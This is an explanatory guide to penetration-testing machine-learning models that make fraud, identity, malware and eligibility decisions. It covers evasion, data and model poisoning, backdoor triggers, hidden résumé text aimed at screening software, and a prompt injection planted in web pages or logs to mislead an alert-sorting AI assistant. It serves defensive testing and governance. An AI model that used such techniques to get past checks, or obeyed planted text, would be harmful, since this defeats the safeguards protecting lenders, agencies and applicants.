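# Penetration testing of machine-learning models that make security and eligibility decisions

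## Models that decide, and how they can be tampered with

Penetration testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could do to it. They have traditionally targeted networks, servers and applications, and considered a test successful if they obtained a password, a restricted file or control of a machine. Many organisations now leave decisions to machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past examples rather than from a programmer. These models block files, admit people by recognising their faces, flag payments as fraud, and sort applications for credit or jobs. A decision-making model is any learned model whose output admits, blocks, grants, refuses or routes a case, alone or with light human review. An attacker who can influence that output may achieve their goal without breaking into any computer.

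### One payment, from input to action

The payments company Stripe sells online shops a fraud filter named Radar, and Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes how it reaches a decision. When a customer enters a card number, an email address and a delivery address, Radar's models combine hundreds of risk factors about the payment with data from other businesses on Stripe's network to produce a score from 0 to 99. A score of 75 or more means high risk, and Radar blocks the payment by default. A score from 65 to 74 means elevated risk, and Radar lets the payment through by default, though shops on some plans can send it to a person for review. In the documentation's sample records, a payment that scored 92 failed, one that scored 68 went to manual review, and one that scored 23 went through.

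The scores 65 and 75 are the thresholds at which the system switches from one action to another. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, shops can change these thresholds and write their own rules based on fields such as the billing address, the amount, or the number of recent cards from one IP address.

The system computes a score s(x) for a case x and blocks the case when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Lowering a payment's score from 92 to 76 doesn't help a fraudster, because Radar still blocks the payment, but lowering it from 76 to 74 is enough to avoid the block. A tester therefore has to record the action as well as the score. The reported score can also be misleading because Stripe deliberately modifies it for a small subset of payments to measure how its models perform.

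### Who has a reason to cheat

A security decision, such as blocking a fraudulent payment, is meant to stop an adversary, and people who build fraud filters or malware detectors expect someone to try to get past them. An eligibility decision determines whether a person or firm gets something, such as credit, a benefit or a job interview. Applicants can be adversaries too, because they want a particular answer and very often write the evidence themselves. People who build eligibility models can more easily overlook this and worry only about accuracy and fairness.

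*1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of about 200,000 résumés, of which 1% held hidden text meant to manipulate automated screening. A Japanese summary of the same study, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), gives the counts as 2,030 of 196,682. "Prompts" is a loose term for most of these, since more than nine in ten contained no command to the software, only data, most often lists of skills. The share was already roughly 0.6 to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, so some of this predates the spread of generative AI and was probably aimed at plain keyword matching. The 1% is a rough count of attempts because the detector makes some mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

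People also try to fool models to claim benefits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check people's identities. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people to claim unemployment benefits. The attackers targeted a security decision, whether the face was the right one, because they had to pass it before they could be found eligible for the money.

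### Four places to tamper

An attacker can change the result of s(x) ≥ t by altering the case x, the model's training data, the stored model file, or the threshold t and the rules around it.

The input lies within reach of every customer and applicant. A fraudster chooses the amount, the delivery address and the hour of the purchase.

Training data is often easier to reach than it sounds, because organisations collect it from the people they judge. Stripe feeds shops' fraud reports back into its models, so a dishonest shop, or a thief with a shop's login, has some influence on what the models learn. A tester has to measure how much influence that is.

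The stored model is a file of learned numbers, called parameters. Anyone who can replace or edit that file can replace s without changing any training examples.

An attacker can change a decision without fooling the model, by altering its settings or the surrounding rules, or by causing an error. If a shop adds a payment to Radar's allow list, Radar stops blocking later attempts with that card or email address, however high they score. Raising the blocking threshold from 75 to 95 would have a similar effect on every card, for payments scoring below the new threshold. If an error prevents Radar from evaluating a payment, Radar reports the risk as unknown, and in Stripe's sample record of such a case the payment goes through. An attacker who could cause that error might get a payment through without lowering its score.

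Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether the attacker controls a finished model's inputs, the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. They leave attacks on the platform around the model, which would include most changes to a threshold or allow list, to conventional cybersecurity. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), an earlier technical report from the US research organisation MITRE, divides attacks slightly differently, with a separate class for those that alter a system's behaviour while it runs. For a tester, how these attacks are classified matters less than whether someone tests for them. An allow list goes unchecked if the network team and the model team each assume that the other has checked it.

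### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model makes the wrong decision about it. The attacker starts from a case x that the model would block and looks for an altered case x′ with s(x′) < t that still serves the attacker's purpose, such as malware that still runs or a stolen card that still buys goods. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains that such cases exist because a model only approximates the boundary its designers intended. Where the two boundaries differ, an altered input can cross the learned boundary without crossing the intended one. Winder and colleagues give an example from Cylance, whose antivirus product relied on a learned model. Researchers added strings of text to malware without changing its behaviour, and the product no longer detected it.

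Poisoning means changing what a model learns from so that it makes wrong decisions. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers for a few chosen cases. The attacker does not always need to control the labels (the "malicious" or "harmless" tags on training examples). In malware detection, an attacker can submit files to a threat-sharing platform and let antivirus products label them. Some attackers want the model to flag harmless files. In 2015, according to *Security and Privacy*, an antivirus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files to its collection portal as viruses so that its product would raise false alarms. NIST also uses the term for direct changes to a model's parameters, which it calls model poisoning. Testers need to check for this separately, because someone can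 replace a model file after training even if the training records are clean.

A backdoor is a planted weakness that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In a 2017 demonstration described by Vassilev and colleagues, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An attacker who uses training data to plant a backdoor must tamper with the training set and later add the trigger to an input. Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training code or the model file. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors because the model can behave normally without the trigger.

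Spammers practised evasion before much had been written about it. They misspelled tell-tale words and added words typical of wanted mail, mostly by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues trace the research back to Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that attackers could evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake suspicious traffic to mislead a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues added long runs of words from legitimate mail to the spam a filter learned from, after which the filter blocked more legitimate messages. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used access to a model's internals to calculate evasive inputs from its gradients, which give the direction in which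 a change to the input moves the output fastest. Szegedy's group showed that small changes calculated this way could fool deep neural networks that classify images, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

### Counting errors and counting attacks

A decision-making model can wrongly let a case through (a false pass) or wrongly stop one (a false block).

Suppose a tester has 1,000 malicious files and the model blocks 950 of them. The other 50 are false passes, and no attacker had to do anything to produce them. The tester now alters the 950 blocked files, keeping each one in working order, and 190 of them get through. The attack success rate is the share the attacker turned, out of the attacked cases that the model first decided correctly. Here it is 190/950, or 20%. The model still blocks 760 of the original 1,000, so detection under attack is 76%. The two figures are linked:

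detection under attack = detection before attack × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

An attack success rate should exclude files that passed before the attacker changed them. By the end 240 of the 1,000 files have passed, but 50 of them passed untouched, so the rate is 190 of 950, or 20%, rather than 24%. False blocks need a separate count, on harmless files at the same threshold. Without it, a bad model can look good, since a model that blocked every file would have an attack success rate of zero.

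### What a penetration test is for

Organisations already use model validation to check that a model suits its intended use and performs well enough on the cases they expect. An accuracy benchmark scores models on a fixed set of examples so that people can compare them. A fairness audit compares approval or error rates between groups. A credit model could do well on all three and still approve anyone who learned which answer on the form to change, because none of them involves someone studying the model and adapting to it.

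A malware classifier can perform much worse on evasive files than on ordinary ones, even when no one has adapted those files to evade it. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier built from decision trees on about 2.6 million files collected over 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. With its threshold set to wrongly block 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones, close to the 950 in 1,000 in the example above. They also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all initially missed. The classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision and detection where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test set to 0.5722 on the challenge files.

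Part of that fall occurred because this measure drops when malicious files are rarer, and they made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the mix with the challenge files. Still, Joyce and colleagues conclude that their classifiers struggle with the challenge files, just as the antivirus products first did. The challenge set is still a benchmark of files that had evaded other companies' products, and nobody altered them to beat this classifier in particular.

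Penetration testing adds evidence that an adversary with stated means can turn a weakness into a result. For conventional systems, the result is usually access to something. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) extends the idea to learned models. Under its definition, a system is penetrated when an attacker can feasibly induce model-driven behaviour that violates an operational objective, under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack, such as "the door admits only authorised people". A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can reach. The paper also sets out testing steps and a list of evidence to record, but it reports no experiment, and its worked example is hypothetical.

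An ordinary model error does not meet the definition of a penetration. If a face recognition system opens the door to a stranger because the corridor was dark, it has failed its objective, but nobody made it fail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues class this as a non-security model failure, a matter for quality assurance. NIST's taxonomy also excludes plain inaccuracy. The same wrong decision becomes a penetration once a tester shows that an intruder could cause it, for instance by switching off the light. The harm is the same in both cases, so the distinction rests mainly on the evidence and on who is responsible for the problem.

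The definition is harder to apply when an applicant improves a score honestly. Suppose a woman learns that a lender's model penalises high card balances. She pays hers off, applies, and gets a loan the model would have refused her a month earlier. She had a feasible way to influence the model, she used it on purpose, and the decision changed. If the lender's objective is to lend to people who are likely to repay, and paying off the debt made her likelier to repay, there is no penetration. Now suppose she borrowed the money from her brother for a week and returned it after the approval. Every figure on her form was accurate on the day, assuming the form did not ask about private loans, but the model approved someone no likelier to repay than before. If she falls short of the lender's standard, the objective has failed, and under a threat model that includes applicants who time their finances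 this way, the definition is met even though her evidence was true.

The hidden résumé text is ambiguous in the same way. An applicant might list in white letters only skills she really has. That may not violate the objective "rank candidates by their qualifications", in which case Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call it behavioural susceptibility, meaning that the attacker influenced the model without violating a defined objective. It is a penetration if the objective is "the software scores only what a recruiter can see on the page". Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise owners of high-impact systems to define the objectives before testing begins. Cases like these are a good reason to do so, because an owner who has already seen the results can choose an objective that the attack didn't violate.

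## Finding the models and recording what an attacker could reach

An owner can define objectives only for models they know about, and in many organisations nobody has a full list. The security team buys a malware scanner, the compliance team rents an identity check, data scientists build a fraud score, and a customer service manager switches on a new feature in software the company already uses. A tester therefore starts by finding the models, then records what an outsider can reach around each one.

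### Working back from decisions

Interviews are usually the best place to start, because the people who run a process know what it decides even if they don't know how. The tester asks what happens between a customer pressing "submit" and getting an answer. For every action that software takes alone, or that a person nearly always confirms, the tester asks which system acted, what value it read before acting, and where that value came from. The tester traces each value back to a person, a rule somebody wrote, or a learned model.

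Suppose a loan applicant is refused eight seconds after applying. The loan system sends the refusal because a field named "route" contains "decline". A rule set that field because a score exceeded 80, and the score came from a model that nobody in the loan department has heard of. Finding the model takes three questions, each to a different team.

Staff often answer that a person makes the decision. The tester can then ask how many cases that person sees in an hour and how often they overrule the software. Someone who confirms 99 suggestions in 100, at twenty seconds each, is reviewing them only lightly, so the model belongs on the list. Complaint handlers are also worth interviewing because they hear about the decisions that nobody can explain.

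Contracts and invoices reveal models that no interviewee mentions. Useful search terms include "score", "detection", "verification" and "automated", because vendors often advertise the result and mention the model only in technical documents. Procurement records miss free trials, purchases on a company card, and models that a vendor adds to an existing product in an ordinary update, though release notes mention some of these added models.

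Developers may also have a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. A machine-learning bill of materials also covers models and datasets, with fields for a model's version, origin and training data. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for such lists, both support these entries. The lists work best for models that an organisation's own developers downloaded and built into their software. A model that runs on a vendor's computers may appear only as a small library for calling it. The lists also do not show how a model's output affects a decision. A tester can learn from one that the loan system contains a fraud classifier, but not that a score above 80 leads to a refusal.

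Programs call each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), and logs of these calls show which systems request a result from another program before they act. The tester looks for a system that sends out a case and gets back a short reply with a field such as "score", "label" or "confidence". Where encryption hides the content, the destination address may still identify a vendor. The logs need to cover more than a month to include jobs that run at the month's end. Even then, they miss any model that runs inside the program that makes the decision, or that receives its cases in an overnight file.

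Comparing two of these searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose interviews find 20 models, traffic logs find 15, and 12 models appear in both. The logs caught 12 of the 20 models known from interviews, or 60%. If they caught 60% of all the models, the total is

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

The two searches together found 23 different models, which leaves an estimated two undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate of two is probably too low, because the method assumes that the searches are independent, and both can easily miss a model that runs inside another program.

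### Models inside vendor products

Many organisations get a decision-making model without setting out to buy one. A shop that signs up with Stripe to take card payments can get a fraud model with the service. Recruitment software may rank résumés, and an email service may decide which attachments reach staff. Vendors call these features "reputation", "risk engine" or "smart routing", so the tester has to ask directly whether any output depends on something learned from data. If so, the tester also needs to ask when the model last changed, whose data it learns from, and whether the customer may test it.

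The vendor may not answer all of them. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, April 2026), US bank regulators acknowledge that parts of a vendor's product may be proprietary, so a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. They still advise banks to validate such products and monitor their results.

Under the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a federal agency that cannot see the code, model or data behind an important system must test it another way. It can, for example, send the system cases and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. Sending the cases directly is much better for a tester who wants to imitate an attacker, because a vendor who knows which cases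 are coming can prepare for them.

One vendor model can also support several decisions. If a company uses the same face-matching service to open accounts and to reset forgotten passwords, an attack that works on one probably works on the other. The list should therefore have a line for each decision as well as each product.

### What existing inventories capture and miss

Large US banks already keep lists of their models. In SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, regulators describe a comprehensive inventory of models in use or under development as common industry practice. They don't prescribe the inventory's fields, but it should contain enough information for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together.

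Which systems go on the list depends on what counts as a model. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This covers a typical fraud score but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A bank could therefore reasonably omit the allow list and many of the rules around the score, although changing either can reverse a decision. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, but the regulators still expect a bank's wider risk management to decide what controls those systems need.

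SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and on models used against money laundering, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds SR 26-2 excludes.

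SR 26-2 also contains nothing about attackers, which is a larger omission for a tester. The guidance defines "model risk" as possible financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and a bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. By that standard, a model that values a large loan portfolio deserves close attention even if no outsider can influence it, while an email scanner might get very little even though any stranger can send it a file.

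US federal agencies publish a broader list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. The instructions, in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, cover AI from vendors and AI embedded in other systems, where models tend to be overlooked.

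The same instructions let agencies report some common uses collectively, with one entry for the whole agency. These uses include sorting incoming email, unlocking phones by face recognition, and managing or implementing security controls for information systems. An agency could have a dozen models that block files and network connections, and certify only that it uses AI for cybersecurity. It must report a security control separately if the use is high-impact. Under OMB's memorandum, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to services. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lists as high-impact a product that detects unusual behaviour and enforces a response automatically.

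Agencies make that classification themselves, and they sometimes change it. They had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy moved its two deployed high-impact uses out of the category, which exempted them from the safeguards, and that the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. It also reports that the General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels. The reclassifications may have been correct, but a tester who filters the federal inventory for "high-impact" will get a list that depends partly on how each agency read the definition.

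Several of the inventory's fields would help a tester. Agencies describe the system's outputs and training data, name the vendor, and, for deployed high-impact uses, state whether they have tested the system, whether it has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. The inventory has no field for who can alter the inputs or the training data, so an agency could complete the entry for a benefits model without recording that applicants write most of its inputs.

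### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter duties for riskier systems, addresses attacks on models mainly in Article 15 (reproduced on the *Article 15* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning (attacks on the training data or pre-trained components) and evasion (inputs designed to make the model err).

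A provider might argue that a loan applicant is not an unauthorised third party, since the lender invited her to fill in the form. Article 15 weakens that argument by separately mentioning inputs designed to cause a mistake, without specifying who sends them. The article requires providers to declare how accurate a system is and to take security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no maximum attack success rate.

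According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an analysis of the law as first proposed, the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model file. A tester can reasonably read that as including the threshold and the rules around the model.

A draft standard, prEN 18282, may supply more of the missing detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises it as covering data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion, and as giving objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a security goal. Systems that conform to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally published for the purpose, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.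 The others, including prEN 18282, were still in development after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Those delays are one reason the EU changed the timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley adds that a vendor that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep supplying that type without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A buyer in 2028 could therefore still get a system to which Article 15 does not yet apply.

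The same regulation restates that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part of Article 15. A tester who receives such a declaration should check whether it covers evasion and poisoning or only ordinary software security.

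### The models that fall outside the high-risk list

All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and many of the models that adversaries most want to fool are not classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems are. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk category. Three kinds of security model fall outside the category for other reasons.

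Point 5(b) of Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. The exclusion applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents, bank statements or income statements, which is excluded even if its output is later used in a credit assessment. The exclusion does not extend to life and health insurance. An insurer's system for assessing risk remains high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, unless the fraud part is a distinct system.

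Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from their bodies or behaviour without their active involvement. It excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip is therefore outside the list, but a gate that also compares the face with a criminal database is on it. The European Commission says point 1(a) also excludes a face scanner that admits people to a restricted area such as a power plant, because they knowingly present themselves to the camera.

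Annex III contains no such exception for cybersecurity. The Commission infers one from the critical infrastructure entry, which covers only "safety components", and from an explanatory recital that distinguishes those from cybersecurity components. A model used solely for cybersecurity, such as one that detects unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses, is not a safety component. Regulation 2026/1744 narrows the term further, to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

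The identity exception exists because verification is likely to have only a minor effect on people's fundamental rights compared with mass identification. That is a sensible basis for a law about rights, but it doesn't account for what an attacker could gain. The power plant's scanner may intrude very little on the people who use it, but most penetration testers would still put it near the top of their lists.

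OMB's memorandum uses different criteria. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for controlling access to government facilities, for detecting fraud against government services, or for controlling access, by biometrics or other means, to the systems through which people claim benefits. The face check that criminals attacked to claim unemployment benefits in 2020 would fit the last category if a federal agency relied on it. An organisation that works in both jurisdictions could find the same kind of model on only one of the lists, so it still needs its own record of what attackers can reach.

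### A record for the tester

Non-binding guidance on Article 15 from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) is closer to how a tester works. It advises organisations to identify a system's assets and the people and organisations that interact with it, connect the two, and only then look for vulnerabilities. One of its two running examples is a system that grants aid automatically.

The record below applies the same idea in seven fields. "Decision and authority" states what the model can make happen, at what threshold, and whether a person has to agree. "Who writes each input" requires an answer for every input the model reads. For example, an applicant can edit a bank statement they upload, even though a bank produced the original, but not one the lender fetches directly from the bank.

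"What the caller sees" means everything the person submitting a case can learn from the response, including how long it takes. The retraining field records where new examples come from and how often the model changes. The owner field should name someone who can approve a test and order a fix, or two people if no one person can do both. "Fallback" describes what happens when the model fails or doesn't answer. "Last test" gives the date, the model version and the kind of test.

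This example uses an invented lender that makes personal loans online, averaging €8,000. The lender has four models that make decisions. Model A, from a vendor, scans email attachments. Model B, also from a vendor, compares an applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Model C is the lender's own application-fraud score. Model D reads customers' requests for payment relief. It is a fixed-answer model, which picks from a set list of answers and returns a probability for each. The lender accepts D's answer automatically when its probability is at least 0.90 and otherwise sends the request to a person. This rule is called a confidence gate.

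| | A: attachment scanner | B: selfie check | C: fraud score | D: payment relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision and authority** | Delivers or quarantines a file, automatically | Accepts an identity automatically; otherwise asks for another try or refers to staff | Refuses at 80 or more; sends 60–79 to an investigator; passes the rest to the credit check | Grants a three-month pause, refuses, or asks for documents; automatic at 0.90 or more |
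| **Who writes each input** | Sender writes the whole file | Applicant supplies both pictures and controls the phone | Applicant writes income, employer and address; applicant's browser reports the device; credit bureau supplies the history | Borrower writes the request; lender supplies the payment record |
| **What the caller sees** | Usually nothing, but anyone can buy the product and try files on it | Pass or "try again", up to three times | Refusal, or a delay that gives away a review; no score | An answer within minutes; can write again the same day |
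| **Retraining source and rhythm** | Vendor, from customers' files; dates unknown | Vendor, source unknown; about every four months | Lender, from investigators' findings and missed first payments; monthly | Vendor, dates unknown; lender edits the list of answers |
| **Owner** | IT security | Compliance | Fraud team; head of lending sets the thresholds | Collections |
| **Fallback** | Mail goes through unscanned after 60 seconds; laptops scan files again on opening | Staff compare the pictures | Investigators take every application | Staff read the request |
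| **Last test** | Vendor's own figures | Outside laboratory, 14 months ago, on an older version | Accuracy check in January; no attack test | Accuracy on 500 old requests; no attack test |

The lender's tester could not have found all of these models with a single search. A and B appear in procurement records. C appears in the developers' component list but not in any contract. D came as an added feature in the collections team's correspondence software, and the tester found it only by asking who decides on payment relief.

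The European high-risk list is little help to this lender in choosing what to test. A, B and C all fall outside it, assuming that each does only what the table describes, but it is unclear whether D does. The Commission counts offering loans and extending a credit line as essential services and treats creditworthiness checks for them as high-risk, but it excludes systems that only monitor exposure for internal purposes after the loan is made. None of its worked examples for credit deals with payment relief. D looks much like a creditworthiness assessment if it judges whether a borrower can afford to resume payments, but the case for treating it as high-risk is weaker if it only sorts requests by the reason given. The final guidelines may settle this, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission scheduled them for the end of 2026.

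### Which model to test first

It is useful to start with how much money an attacker could take before anyone noticed. For C, the first warning is often a missed first payment, about six weeks after the loan. A group that got ten fraudulent applications a week past the model could collect 60 loans in that time, worth €480,000. The same €480,000 is at risk through B, because an impostor has to pass both B and C to get a loan. An impostor who passes B under a stolen name may also find C easier to pass, because C then uses the victim's clean credit history.

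For D, suppose each wrongly granted pause costs the lender €100 and the collections team reviews the pauses every quarter. If 300 pauses were wrongly granted in a quarter, the lender would lose €30,000. There is no comparable figure for A, because one infected file might do nothing or might close the company for a week.

The tester should begin with C. It is the last fraud check before the money leaves, nobody has tested it against an adaptive attacker, and the lender can copy it and start at once. The test will need repeating because C is retrained monthly. B comes second. The potential loss is as large as with C, but an outside laboratory has tested an older version, and the lender needs the vendor's permission, which it should request now. D comes third because each mistake costs little, although a first test would be cheap.

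A comes last, even though it might lead to the greatest damage, because the laptops scan files again and the lender can't repair a vendor's model. Without the second scan, it would come first. The lender can change the fallback setting the same day, though, and shouldn't wait to do so. According to the fallback field, mail goes through unscanned when the scanner is slow, so an attacker may only need a file that takes longer than 60 seconds to scan.

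Many organisations would instead rate the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The ratings are only labels for ranges, which often grow much faster than the labels do, so the product is not a measurement. For example, if each step stands for a tenfold increase, a likelihood of 1 might mean once in a hundred years and a likelihood of 5 a hundred times a year or more, while an impact of 1 might mean €100 and an impact of 5 €1 million.

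Two weaknesses at the lender show that multiplying the ratings can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. In the first, borrowers find a wording that makes D grant relief, which happens 100 times a year at €100 each. The ratings are 5 and 1, so the product is 5. In the second, a forger gets past B once in ten years and takes a loan of about €10,000. The ratings are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. The forger ranks higher, but the expected loss from the forger is about €1,000 a year, compared with €10,000 a year from the wording.

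With a likelihood rating f and an impact rating i on these scales, the expected yearly loss in euros is

10^(f − 3) × 10^(i + 1) = 10^(f + i − 2)

The loss depends on the sum of the ratings, not their product. Ratings of 5 and 1, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 all represent a loss of €10,000 a year, but their products are 5, 8 and 9. Adding the ratings would correct the arithmetic for these scales, but not for others.

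It would not fix the likelihood rating. Before a test, nobody knows how hard C is to fool, so a rating of 2 is a guess at what the test should measure. Rating B and C separately also hides the fact that they guard the same loans. Attackers, unlike floods or hardware faults, repeat whatever works. If someone posts the successful wording online, 100 undeserved pauses a year could become 1,000 in a month, and D's likelihood rating would still be 5.

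## Choosing the attacker, the limits and the pass mark

Before the lender's tester sends any altered applications to model C, the fraud score, the tester and the head of lending need to agree on what C must achieve, which attacker the test imitates, and what result counts as a failure.

### From an objective to a failure criterion

Allahbakhsh and colleagues start planning with an objective that a test could show to be false. "The fraud score should be robust" is too vague because almost any result would fit it. A testable version for C might be "When an outside applicant alters and resubmits fraudulent applications that C scored at 60 or more, up to five times each, fewer than 5% of them must get a score below 60."

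The tester then traces the behaviour that serves this objective from the model's output to the action that follows. An attacker who lowers a score from 85 to 70 turns C's refusal into a review, but no money leaves unless the investigator also makes a mistake.

The third step is to list what the attacker can influence, including indirectly. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' worked example, the target is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts, and the attacker reaches it only by planting text in a web page or log entry that the assistant later reads. C's applicants can't write their own credit history, but someone using a stolen name could influence it by opening a small account and repaying it promptly before applying for the loan.

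The tester defines failure before running any attacks. For C, a score below 60 is a failure, and a score from 60 to 79 is a failure only if the investigator approves the application. The tester also scores every fraudulent application unaltered, to exclude those that would have passed anyway. Some attacks may work only under certain settings, such as when the credit bureau's data is missing. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this conditional penetration, and changing the settings may fix it without a new model.

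The 5% limit needs a reason behind it, and for fraud the attacker's profit is a good place to look. Let q be the chance that an impostor passes the selfie check, B, and p the chance of then getting past C. If a successful attempt brings in G and each attempt costs c, fraud pays when p × q × G > c. The break-even value of p is

p = c / (q × G) = €200 / (0.5 × €8,000) = 0.05

This assumes that half of impostors pass B, that the later credit check stops none of them, and that a stolen identity, a phone number and the attacker's time together cost €200. If identities became cheaper and c fell to €40, the limit for C would drop to 1%. If a better selfie check cut q to 0.1, with c at €200, the limit would rise to 25%. The pass mark for one model therefore depends on the controls around it. This calculation doesn't suit sabotage, because an attacker who wants to damage the lender won't care about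 breaking even.

### Describing the attacker

An attacker profile records the role, knowledge, access, budget and goal of the attacker that a test imitates. The table gives four profiles for C, and in each one the attacker wants to get a fraudulent loan approved.

| | Outside applicant | Loan officer | Fraud investigator | Credit bureau employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can change** | Own form and device | Any field before C scores it | The findings C learns from | The credit history of chosen people |
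| **Knows** | The questions on the form | The thresholds and some of the inputs | Why C flagged past cases | The format of the bureau's data |
| **Sees** | Refusal or delay | The score | The score on reviewed cases | Nothing, without an accomplice who applies |
| **Attempts** | About five per identity | Dozens a day | About 30 findings a day | A few before someone notices |
| **Main cost** | €200 per identity | Risk of dismissal and prosecution | Risk of dismissal and prosecution | Risk of dismissal and prosecution |

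The roles overlap more than the table shows. The investigator is also a labeller, because their judgements become the labels on training examples. Because C also learns from missed first payments, a thief who makes the first payment and then disappears has labelled their own application as honest. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's engineers, suggests asking who can contribute to the training data and which parts of it outsiders can influence. It also includes suppliers as possible attackers, such as a machine-learning provider that plants a bypass in a customer's model.

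The attacker's knowledge can be full (the model's parameters, inputs and training data), partial (perhaps the type of model and a list of inputs) or none. Researchers call a test white-box if the attacker has full knowledge and black-box if the attacker has none. Most real attackers know something, since C's application form shows many of its inputs.

Whether the attacker sees a score or only a decision can matter more than how much they know. Suppose an application scores 92 and there are 20 possible changes to it, nine of which would each lower the score by 4 points. An attacker who sees scores can try each change once, keep the nine that helped and, if the effects add up, reach 56 on the 21st query. An attacker who sees only decisions gets 20 refusals and can't tell which changes helped, because no single change brings the score below 80. C falls between these cases, since the applicant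 can infer from the delay before a review that the score has dropped below 80.

Counting queries is a common way to measure an attacker's effort, but it leaves out skill and time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker profile should therefore give a budget in hours and money as well as in queries.

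### How much access the tester should have

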